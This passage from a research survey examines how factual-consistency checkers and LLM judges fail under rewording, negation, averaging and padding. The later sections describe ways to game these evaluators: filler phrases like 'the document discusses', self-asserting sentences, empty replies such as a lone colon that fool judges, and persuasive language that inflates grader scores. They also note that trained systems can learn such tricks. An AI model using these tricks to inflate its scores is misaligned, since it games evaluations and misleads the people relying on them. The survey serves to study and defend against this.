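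GPT-4's main difficulty was finding the change. When Laban and colleagues showed it the original summary as well as the edited one, its score rose to 88.9%, two points below the human estimate. In normal use, a checker has no unedited summary to compare with.

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, made a harder version of SummEdits. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus replace a single stretch of text in each summary, then removed every edit that only changed a date or number or swapped in an antonym. The final set has 2,121 unsupported summaries, plus 2,120 supported ones from SummEdits. The best of 22 language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 73.7% right. MiniCheck got 60.0% and AlignScore 57.4%.

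Models with similar overall scores again differed in how many unsupported summaries they caught. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught only 53.7%, while GPT-4o, which scored 73.3% overall, caught 72.5%. All 22 models accepted the same 60 unsupported summaries. Thorat and colleagues read these and found mainly unfounded additions, wrong inferences and slight shifts in meaning.

People checked only a pilot sample of the new edits. In that sample, about 93% of the suitably small edits by the two models introduced an error. If the same holds for the whole set, a perfect checker would score about 96%, so wrong labels can't explain most of the shortfall. But the final set may have a higher share of wrong labels, because the filter removed the most obvious errors.

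Thorat and colleagues also asked the models to explain each error. Models sometimes labelled a summary unsupported but identified the wrong part as the error, which was the most common fault in the bad explanations the researchers analysed (45.4%). Claude 3 Opus detected 67% of the unsupported summaries, but its combined score for detecting and explaining them was only 0.49 out of 1.

### NoCha and evidence spread over a whole book

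A contradiction is even harder to detect when no single passage is enough to reveal it. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked people to write true and false claims about novels they had recently read. Their test, NoCha, has 1,001 minimal pairs about 67 books, which average about 98,500 words. Nearly all the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so that models couldn't rely on discussions of them in the training data.

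One example on the NoCha website comes from the novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character can't work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the false one is that she can. She fails because the "key" is actually a cure for a poison. In another novel, either of two men could be the father of a missing woman's baby. The answer emerges much later, when one of them tells a young woman that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the true claim about the father on the ground that the text never names him.

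The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and a pair counts as correct only if the model labels both claims correctly. Random guessing would therefore get 25% of pairs right, compared with 50% in BUMP's pairwise ranking. In 2024, GPT-4o got 55.8% of its pairs right, Claude 3 Opus 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. None of the five open models did better than guessing.

Human readers agreed with the labels on 148 of 152 single claims, or 97.4%. The comparable figure for GPT-4o, its accuracy on single claims, was about 77%.

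Scoring by pairs also keeps a model from gaining by favoring one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to reject claims, accepting only 55.3% of the true ones and rejecting 83.5% of the false ones. Claude 3 Opus tended to accept them, with 82.2% of the true claims accepted and 64.7% of the false ones rejected. Three of the researchers also checked the explanations for books they had read, and found mistakes in 15 of the 69 that GPT-4o had given for correct labels.

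Karpinska and colleagues had readers mark how much of the book each of 121 pairs depended on. The six commercial models together got these shares right:

| Evidence needed | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 59.8% |
| One longer passage | 47.6% |
| The book as a whole | 41.6% |

The length of the source adds to the difficulty, but it can't be the only cause. GPT-4 Turbo scored perfectly on a standard test of finding one planted sentence in a text of similar length, but it got 40.2% of NoCha's pairs right.

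### Results from 2025 and 2026

According to *PRELUDE* (2025), language models had largely solved the public part of NoCha by August 2025. That part covers only classic novels, which were very likely in the models' training data, along with much commentary on them. Karpinska and colleagues keep the pairs about recent books private. *PRELUDE*'s own test uses books from the same period or earlier and remained hard, so familiarity with a book isn't always enough for a model to do well. One difference between the tests is that NoCha's claims are often close in meaning to statements in the book.

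Using models to write and check such pairs is faster and cheaper than using people, but it can make the test easier. *CLIPPER* (2025) includes a test set of 1,000 machine-made pairs about 53 books, and its developers describe NoCha's human-written claims as much harder to verify. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), which concerns pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, points out that the validating model and the tested models may prefer the same sentences, in which case the validator discards the items that the tested models would have failed. The same could happen in tests of consistency checkers whenever a language model decides which edits to keep.

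The language models scored above date from 2023 to early 2025, and judges have improved a great deal since. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other models on mistakes people had made in their own writing. It suggests that current models can find most errors that conflict with the surrounding text but have more trouble when finding the error takes outside knowledge. A checker that is given a source mostly deals with the easier kind of error.

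Reversed relations still cause trouble, however, as the misses in Bai and colleagues' and Hobbs and Hinson's 2026 tests showed.

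## Harmless rewording that makes checkers reject true claims

Checkers also make false rejections, when an edit that changes no fact pushes a supported claim's score below the cut-off. For example, a source might read, "The Harwick ferry resumed service on Monday after a two-week closure, once engineers had replaced a faulty valve." The original claim repeats that sentence without the word "Harwick". The source supports this claim and every edited version of it.

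| Edit | Edited claim |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | With a bad valve swapped out, the boat was sailing again on Monday, two weeks after it stopped. |
| Simplification | The ferry closed for two weeks. Engineers replaced a faulty valve. The ferry resumed service on Monday. |
| Synonyms | The ferry restarted service on Monday after a two-week shutdown, once engineers had replaced a defective valve. |
| Smaller vocabulary | The ferry service started again on Monday after the ferry service had stopped for two weeks, once engineers had replaced a faulty valve. |
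| Compression | Engineers replaced a faulty valve, and the ferry resumed Monday after two weeks. |
| Dropped detail | The ferry resumed service on Monday. |
| Equivalent negation | The ferry did not resume service until Monday, two weeks after it closed, once engineers had replaced a faulty valve. |

Dropping a detail changes what a claim says, but the shorter claim usually needs less support. Equivalent negation adds "not" and adjusts the rest of the sentence to keep the same meaning, unlike the negations that reverse a claim.

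### Shortened claims in AdvFact

AdvFact (2021) includes an early test of dropped details. Chen and colleagues added it because missing details were the most common cause of the FactCC mistakes they had studied. In one such mistake, FactCC rejected a correct claim that "Rudd" had pleaded guilty to drug possession and threatening to kill. The claim left out his first name and the fact that he was AC/DC's drummer.

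Their software splits each sentence into nested phrases, then deletes prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses. They call this syntactic pruning. All the shortened claims count as supported. The original claims also all count as supported in two of the six base sets, the sentences copied from the article and the human-written summaries, so results before and after pruning can be compared directly for those two. The table shows the percentage of claims accepted.

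| Checker | Copied | Copied, shortened | Human-written | Human-written, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 72.5 | 68.2 | 40.6 | 36.7 |
| FEQA | 81.0 | 72.1 | 36.9 | 35.0 |
| DAE | 67.0 | 69.4 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| NLI with BERT | 76.5 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 74.0 |
| NLI with RoBERTa | 92.9 | 93.6 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| NLI with ELECTRA | 79.7 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 74.0 |

Shortening the claims did little harm. FEQA lost nine points on copied sentences and FactCC lost about four on both sets, while the other checkers changed little or accepted slightly more claims. Chen and colleagues suggest that the NLI models' training data contained examples with omitted details, and that DAE handles omissions because it checks each grammatical link separately. FactCC's training data contained no such omissions. Some of the rejections may be correct, since about a tenth of the shortened claims are mislabeled.

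The difference between copied and human-written claims is much larger. FactCC, FEQA and the RoBERTa model each accepted at least 30 percentage points fewer of the human-written claims, in which 78% of three-word sequences don't appear in the article. A few of those claims contain outside information and should be rejected, but that can't explain the whole gap, because DAE and the BERT model accepted about 77% of them. The BERT and RoBERTa models had the same training data, so the data alone doesn't determine how a checker handles rewording.

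### Corrections and rewrites compared

Ramprasad and Wallace compared the effect of rewording with the effect of fixing an actual error on the same summaries. These came from an earlier project, *GenAudit* (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024), in which eight language models summarised BBC articles, conversations between doctors and patients, and Reddit posts. Hired annotators reviewed the corrections that a fact-checking model proposed, then fixed any remaining errors with as few changes as possible. Only about 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong, so most corrections were small.

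Ramprasad and Wallace took the summaries with errors and scored each one before and after the human correction. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the uncorrected summaries in several ways, including paraphrase, simplification, synonyms, a smaller vocabulary, a new sentence order and equivalent negation. The prompts told GPT-4 not to omit information or alter the meaning. A good checker's score should rise after the correction and stay put after the rewrites. The six checkers responded like this:

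| Checker | After a human correction | After harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Large rise | Shifts with several kinds, marked drop with negation |
| AlignScore | Large rise | Shifts with several kinds |
| GPT-4 with a scoring prompt | Large rise | Mostly stable, marked drop with negation |
| UniEval | Small rise | Larger shifts than after a correction, marked drop with negation |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise at most | Larger shifts than after a correction |
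| QuestEval | No change on average | Drop with negation |

"Large" is relative here, since Ramprasad and Wallace describe increases of 0.1 to 0.15 as comparable to the gains from factual corrections. They report a small gain for SummaC-Conv in one place and none in another.

QuestEval's failure is the most serious, because a developer who used it to compare two summarisers might see no benefit from removing errors. It probably fails because a correction changes only a few words, and few of QuestEval's questions depend on them. Averaging can weaken other checkers' responses in a similar way. If a correction raises the score of one sentence in a five-sentence summary from 0.1 to 0.9, the average rises by 0.16. A paraphrase affects all five sentences, so it would cancel that gain if it lowered each score by 0.16.

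Every checker gave claims lower scores after they were reworded with an equivalent negation. In one example, GPT-4 changed "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author did not realize the test was not on the day they thought, which is clumsy but describes the same mistake.

However, the rewrites still contain the original errors, so they should score low, and these drops are not false rejections. The experiment shows that scores change for reasons unrelated to whether the source supports the summary. To test whether rewording makes checkers reject accurate summaries, a tester has to start with accurate ones.

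### Seven edits on stories, judgments and research papers

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested checkers on reworded summaries of long documents. They used 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers to computer science questions, each based on several papers. The average source ranged from about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the stories to nearly 15,000 for the papers. GPT-4o made seven versions of each summary. Six reworded it, and the seventh added an unrelated sentence from the source.

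Most of the six checkers couldn't process such long sources, so Mujahid and colleagues searched each source for the sentences most similar to each summary sentence. The checker scored the summary sentence against each match and its surrounding text. They then averaged the best score for each summary sentence to get the summary's score, as in the zero-shot version of SummaC. They gave the full document to a newer, seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck.

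These are the average scores for the legal summaries, where rewording had the largest effect. SummaC-ZS is the untrained version of SummaC.

| Checker | Original | Paraphrase | Simplified | Synonyms | Smaller vocabulary | Compressed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
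| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average by 0.14, about as much as a genuine correction raised it in the GenAudit comparison. Every kind of rewording cut BARTScore's score by between a third and slightly more than half. Only negation changed MiniCheck's scores much. The smaller MiniCheck model that Ramprasad and Wallace tested was less stable. Model size may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different summaries.

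Simplification raised the scores of AlignScore and both versions of SummaC. The legal summaries average about 40 tokens per sentence, and one sentence can combine facts from distant parts of a judgment, so that no single passage supports all of it. Splitting it into shorter sentences lets the checker find a good match for each, which would explain why the summary's score rises even though its meaning stays the same.

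On the other two datasets, rewording without negation again moved the averages for MiniCheck and UniEval by no more than 0.04:

| Checker | Stories, original | Stories, paraphrase | Stories, negated | Papers, original | Papers, paraphrase | Papers, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| UniEval | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
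| SummaC-ZS | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Mujahid and colleagues attribute the steadier scores on research papers to the fact that several papers may state the same fact in different words. But AlignScore and SummaC gave the unedited summaries only about 0.2, so the scores could not fall much further. With a cut-off of 0.5, both checkers would have rejected most of these summaries even before rewording.

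Score changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If paraphrasing raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average stays the same, but many verdicts may flip. Mujahid and colleagues therefore measured the size of each change regardless of direction. By that measure, the legal summaries were again the least stable, and AlignScore was the least stable checker on them.

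### When the rewrite itself is wrong

Both experiments rely on a language model to preserve the meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that the model may have introduced some errors but believe they were rare.

*Metamorphic testing* means editing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual review of 967 failures flagged by automatic tests of this kind, which confirmed only 62% of them. Some false alarms came from bad edits, and others occurred because the software that compared the outputs sometimes treated two acceptable answers as a conflict.

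Mujahid and colleagues checked their rewrites with an NLI model, using the original summary as the premise and each rewritten sentence as the hypothesis. They counted how often the model predicted a contradiction.

| Edit | Stories | Judgments | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Simplification | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Synonyms | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Smaller vocabulary | 3.3% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
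| Compression | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Negation | 68.1% | 56.0% | 54.2% |

Contradictions were rarest in the legal summaries, where scores changed most, so outright reversals of fact can't explain much of the change in scores after ordinary rewording. But the contradiction check would miss subtler damage, such as a dropped hedge. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this kind of distortion when language models rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports.

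A stricter check would require the original to entail the rewrite. If the source supports the original and the original entails the rewrite, the source must support the rewrite too. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) goes further and requires entailment in both directions, as AdvERSEM's filter did, taking the lower of the two probabilities:

$$\min\bigl(P(\text{original entails rewrite}),\; P(\text{rewrite entails original})\bigr)$$

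The second direction catches lost information. Lost information matters little when the original is fully supported, but in the GenAudit comparison, GPT-4 could have dropped the detail that made a summary wrong, in which case the checker's higher score would be correct.

Even a strict NLI check can't establish whether a negated sentence keeps the original meaning. When an NLI model flags one, the meaning may really have been reversed, or the model may have wrongly treated "not" as a contradiction, which is the error the test is meant to detect. Mujahid and colleagues interpret the high rates as a sign that GPT-4o did insert negations. They add that a summary may keep its overall meaning even when individual sentences look contradictory.

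Their own example suggests that many of the contradictions are real. The rewrite first changes "computationally expensive" to "not a computationally inexpensive process", which keeps the meaning. But it then says that certain neural networks do not learn from observations of fluids, and that the choice of model does not depend mainly on the physical problem. The original says the opposite in both cases, so a checker should give these sentences low scores.

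MiniCheck's fall from 0.84 to 0.40 on legal summaries therefore reflects both correct and mistaken responses, in unknown proportions. The same doubt applies to Ramprasad and Wallace's finding on negation, because GPT-4 wrote those edits from a similar prompt. Their published example does preserve the meaning, but we can't tell from one example how often the other edits do.

A cleaner test would build the negation from logic. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing how reliably language models reason, starts from logical formulas and changes a conclusion $q$ to $\neg\neg q$, "not not $q$". The two are equivalent by definition, so the only risk is a mistake in putting the formula into words. Using this method to test a checker would produce stilted claims such as "It is not true that the ferry did not resume service", but a rejection would be clearly wrong.

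### False alarms on ordinary text

Faithful paraphrases also cause false alarms when no tester has edited the text. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector of unsupported financial statements with human labels on 50 samples. In one category, eight of the nine false alarms involved faithful paraphrases of statements in the input. In another, six of the seven involved correct figures that the model had written in a form such as "$X million".

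*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) shows why word overlap can't solve the problem. For answers to financial questions, it measures the share of each answer's word sequences that also occur in the source. Many faithful answers were nearly verbatim, but a quarter of all faithful answers had an overlap of 0.150 or less. A quarter of the unsupported answers had an overlap of 0.241 or less, so a cut-off there would catch only that quarter while rejecting more than a quarter of the faithful answers.

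A checker can also learn to reject harmless rewording when its training data is mislabelled. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a detector for errors in translations from Sinhala to English that doesn't reliably accept synonyms. The procedure that labelled its training data had marked some harmless substitutions, such as "stated" for "said", as hallucinations.

The wording of the instructions can affect an LLM judge's verdict, as can the wording of the claim. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks. A judge's verdicts nearly always agreed less when the instructions were reworded than when the same prompt was repeated. The largest drops were mostly in judgements of coherence, so the effect may be smaller when judges check whether a source supports a claim.

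### Why false rejections favour copying

A checker that marks down rewording favors systems that copy. On AdvFact's articles, for instance, FactCC would rank a program that copied random sentences well above the human writers. Readers usually want a summary to combine and condense information from the source, which takes new wording.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, found that summarising systems that took a larger share of their words from the source got higher average scores from FactCC, DAE and an entailment checker. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) reports that the average length of copied passages correlated with human ratings of faithfulness about as well as DAE's scores did, and much better than FactCC's.

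Copying really is safer, however, so part of the preference is justified. Ladhak and colleagues sorted the training examples for a headline-writing task by how much they copied, trained a separate model on each quarter, and asked people to judge the results for 200 articles:

| Headlines | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76% | 83% |
| Model trained on the least copied quarter | 50% | 72% |
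| Model trained on the most copied quarter | 87% | 89% |
| Best choice among the four trained models | 64% | 98% |

For the last row, they used the human judgements to pick the least copied headline that was still faithful. The 98% is an upper limit because they used the same judgements to choose and score the headlines, but it still shows that faithful headlines with plenty of new wording were usually available. A checker that rejects these headlines steers the developer toward copying with no gain in accuracy.

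The same bias can make a new summariser look like an improvement. Ladhak and colleagues tested two methods meant to make summaries more faithful. One raised the share of headlines judged faithful from 83% to 86% and the other raised it to 87%, but both also copied more than the ordinary model. Neither method was consistently better than models that copied equally often.

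## Filler and copied sentences that raise a claim's score

Copying from the source can also hide an error, because averaging lets well-supported sentences make up for a false one.

### How averaging hides an error

Suppose a checker gives the three sentences of a summary scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. The third sentence is false, and the average is 0.63. Adding two copied sentences that score 0.99 each gives

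$$\frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.05 + 0.99 + 0.99}{5} \approx 0.78$$

With a cut-off of 0.7, the checker rejects the original summary and accepts the padded one. In general, if $n$ sentences average $m$ and someone adds $k$ sentences that score $h$, the new average is

$$\frac{nm + kh}{n + k}$$

This is higher than $m$ if $h > m$, and it approaches $h$ as the padding grows. Nine copied sentences would raise the example's score above 0.90.

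Whether the rise is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of ways to detect hallucinations, includes an LLM judge that splits an answer into claims and reports the fraction that are supported. On the padded summary, a judge that made no errors would raise the score from 2 out of 3 to 4 out of 5, and both scores would be accurate. The rise becomes a problem when a developer uses the fraction to decide whether to show users the whole text.

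### Copied sentences in two experiments

Ramprasad and Wallace had a language model add an irrelevant sentence from the source to GenAudit summaries that contained errors. Most of their six checkers then gave disproportionately high scores, and in many cases the score rose as much as, or more than, it did when the actual error was corrected. The exceptions were QuestEval and the LLM judge, which was GPT-4o mini in this experiment.

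In the long-document test by Mujahid and colleagues, GPT-4o's insertion of an unrelated source sentence changed the average scores like this:

| Checker | Judgments | Stories | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.23 → 0.27 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.03 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
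| UniEval | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 → 0.78 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.32 → 0.39 |

Averaging explains much of this. The summaries of judgments average 4.2 sentences, so adding one sentence with a perfect score should raise SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to about 0.50. The story summaries average 12.5 sentences, and the same calculation gives 0.19, which matches the actual SummaC-ZS score.

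This doesn't explain the score gains on the research papers. Their summaries average 43 sentences, so one more sentence should raise the SummaC-ZS score only from 0.18 to 0.20 and the MiniCheck score from 0.32 to 0.34. Some summaries may be much shorter than average and gain more, or GPT-4o may have changed more than the one sentence.

MiniCheck's drop on the judgments is also odd. If the rest of each summary kept its score, the inserted sentences averaged only about 0.53, even though they were supposed to be copied from the source. A sentence taken out of a judgment may refer to "the applicant" or "that decision" without identifying which one. GPT-4o may also have altered some of the sentences it was told to copy.

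### Taking the lowest score instead

The obvious alternative is to score a text by its worst sentence. The example then gets 0.05 no matter how many copied sentences someone adds. Some LLM judges already work this way. Under the judge prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a single unsupported claim is enough to mark the whole response as hallucinated.

The cost is more false rejections, because every sentence is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent of one another, it accepts a fully supported summary of $n$ sentences with probability $0.95^n$. At the typical lengths in the long-document test, that gives:

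| Sentences in the summary | Fully supported summaries rejected |
|---|---|
| 4 (judgments) | 19% |
| 12 (stories) | 46% |
| 43 (papers) | 89% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. But a rule that is tolerable for a short answer is still useless for a long report unless the checker almost never rejects a supported sentence.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model falsify the most important piece of information in long answers to 6,733 questions. For example, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in an answer about Geronimo's tribe. They scored the answers with FActScore, a 2023 metric that splits a text into small claims, checks each one against a trusted source and reports the share that are supported. The falsified answers scored only about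 5% to 7% lower than the originals. A drop of roughly this size is expected, since the average answer contained more than 20 claims.

Their remedy is to have a language model label each small claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, and to flag the answer if any vital claim is unsupported. On questions with a single right answer, about 4 of the 22 small claims were vital. With the same 5% error rate, counting every claim would flag 68% of fully correct answers, while counting only the vital claims would flag about 19%. This rule misses errors in minor details, so it suits a user who wants the question answered correctly better than one who needs every statement supported.

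### Obvious and repeated statements

Padding doesn't have to come from the source. In *CORE* (2024), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies that were either uninformative or repetitive. The uninformative kind says that a footballer is a professional player and belongs to a squad. These were the FActScore results, in percent, with and without a filter that they designed:

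| Biographies | FActScore | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2 gained little from repetition, probably because a model has to generate a true fact about a person before it can repeat it. Obvious statements don't require such a fact, and by making them GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral did with ordinary biographies.

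Jiang and colleagues also showed that filler can hide errors. They took ordinary biographies, falsified each supported fact with a probability of one half, and mixed in sentences from the trained models. With enough filler, the falsified biographies scored higher than the clean ones.

Between splitting and checking, the filter drops any claim that another selected claim implies, and any that follows from a list of statements true of nearly everyone in the domain, such as "X is a person" or "X exists". It favours the most informative of the remaining claims. With the filter on, the falsified biographies never scored higher than the clean ones. But a sentence copied from the source is usually specific and new to the summary, so a filter for obvious and repeated claims would usually keep it.

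Metrics need a test of relevance to catch that kind of padding, and current ones often lack it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored long answers with VeriScore, which checks small claims against web search results. When they removed claims irrelevant to the prompt, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method whose models answered at length. One model was trained with a reward for supported claims, and 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant statements.

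A text can also score well by claiming nothing. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a test of how models use long documents, measures faithfulness as the absence of invented content, so a model that refuses every question scores 100%. When ChatGPT-5-mini was told not to make things up, its faithfulness was highest where it failed to find the answers. Scoring a text by its worst sentence wouldn't help, because a refusal has no sentence that could fail.

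### Tautologies in early NLI tests

In all these cases, the checker could judge every statement correctly and still misjudge the text as a whole. But averaging can't explain why a phrase with no factual content would get a high score by itself.

Researchers have used empty phrases to test NLI models since at least 2018, when Naik, Ravichander and colleagues added tautologies to MNLI's development examples in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They left the labels unchanged because joining a sentence to something that is always true doesn't change what the sentence implies or what implies it. The table shows the average accuracy of six models on one half of the resulting set, where guessing would get 33%.

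| Added text | Where | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.5% |
| "and true is true" | End of the hypothesis | 53.3% |
| "and true is true", five times | End of the premise | 52.8% |
| "and false is not true" | End of the hypothesis | 47.2% |

People had little trouble with sentences that had "and true is true" added to the hypothesis. In a sample of them, people's labels matched the official ones 91% of the time.

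These tautologies made the models more likely to answer "neutral", meaning that the premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. On unedited pairs, wrong "neutral" verdicts made up 33% to 39% of the models' errors. When "and true is true" was added to the hypothesis, they made up at least 74% of errors for five of the six models. A checker built on such a model counts "neutral" as lack of support, so it would have scored the padded claim lower. Naik and colleagues attribute the shift to reduced word overlap, because the added words don't occur in the premise. Even "and false is not true", despite its negation, increased "neutral" verdicts but not "contradiction" verdicts.

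One simple recurrent network learned very little from training on filler. With "and false is not true" throughout its training data, its accuracy on examples containing that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. Its accuracy was 49.0% when the phrase was "green is not red".

### Phrases that score well by themselves

Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that raise a checker's score. They searched each checker's top-scoring fifth of summaries for word pairs that were unusually common there. The top 100 pairs across all checkers included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into a fixed sentence fragment, "the document discusses". They also wrote an assertion, worded slightly differently for each checker, along the lines of "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

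Ramprasad and Wallace scored each empty phrase alone, in place of the summary, and then at the end of the summary. Alone, the phrases scored on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries with SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the summaries raised the scores by 0.10 to 0.15. The LLM judge's scores hardly changed, and Ramprasad and Wallace don't include QuestEval among the checkers that can be gamed. QuestEval checks for omitted content, which an empty phrase can't supply.

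They illustrate the effect with examples they call cherry-picked. In one, AlignScore gives 0.33 to the claim that the PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on November 29, 2013, and 0.76 to the same claim followed by the assertion. The last column below is the plain average of the claim's score and the phrase's score.

| Checker | Claim | Phrase alone | Claim and phrase | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
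| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The combined score is what averaging would give for UniEval and MiniCheck, but well above that for AlignScore and SummaC-Conv. The software may have failed to separate the two sentences and scored them as one. If so, the phrase could have affected how the model scored the claim itself.

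The scores in the "phrase alone" column are the more serious problem. An article about a games console contains no information about whether a summary of it is accurate, so the source doesn't support the assertion, which should score close to 0 under the strict definition. A correct score would have lowered the PlayStation claim's average to about 0.17. High scores are correct for copied sentences, but here the checker is wrong about the added sentence too.

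A gain of 0.10 to 0.15 points is about as much as scores from the better checkers rise when a human corrects a real error, and SummaC-Conv's scores rose more for the phrases than for corrections. Ramprasad and Wallace also compared summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini with summaries by smaller ones such as Llama 7B and BART. Adding the phrases often raised a score more than switching to a larger model did, especially with SummaC-Conv and the specially trained checkers. If a leaderboard used one of these checkers, the developer of a weak summariser could overtake a strong one by ending every summary with the same sentence. The comparison assumes that the larger models are more faithful, which earlier research supports but Ramprasad and Wallace didn't check summary by summary.

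### Is this a fair test?

Ramprasad and Wallace anticipate the objection that nobody built these checkers for inputs like "the document discusses", so their scores on such inputs mean nothing. They answer that researchers present the checkers as working on any pair of document and summary, and that it is unclear what a normal input would be for such a tool.

The objection is partly reasonable for the fragment on its own, since no working summariser produces it. It is weaker for the phrase as part of a summary, because the words came from real summaries and language models often open a summary with "The document discusses". It doesn't apply to copied sentences, which are very common in summaries.

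A developer who runs a checker on the output of a summariser that wasn't optimised for the checker's score may never see a phrase like this. For that developer, the experiment mostly shows that the checker isn't comparing meanings. But anyone who gains from a high score can use such a phrase on purpose, and a system trained to score well on the checker can learn to produce one without anyone intending it.

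### Filler and LLM judges

GPT-4o mini's steadiness in the gaming experiment doesn't extend to every LLM judge or every kind of filler. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. The replies had no content at all. They were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". On a set of questions from many subjects, the judges accepted these shares of them:

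| Judge | Average over ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The two Qwen models show that a larger model isn't necessarily safer. The rates also depend on the questions. On a second set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

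These judges compared a reply with a reference answer rather than a claim with a source. A lone colon is clearly a wrong answer to a question, but it contains no claim that a source could fail to support. The result is still relevant to consistency checking because it shows that a judge can approve a text even when nothing in it matches the reference.

Training helped far more here than it had in 2018. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten replies, even though the replies were not in the training data. Training on thousands of different openings probably generalized better than training on one repeated tautology.

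Filler can also make the text it accompanies seem better, as the assertion phrase does. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions from six sets of mathematics problems. All 14 LLM judges tested were susceptible and often gave the wrong solutions inflated scores. A prompted consistency judge is open to the same attack whenever the claim can contain sentences about its own accuracy.

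## Distracting, long or counterfactual source text

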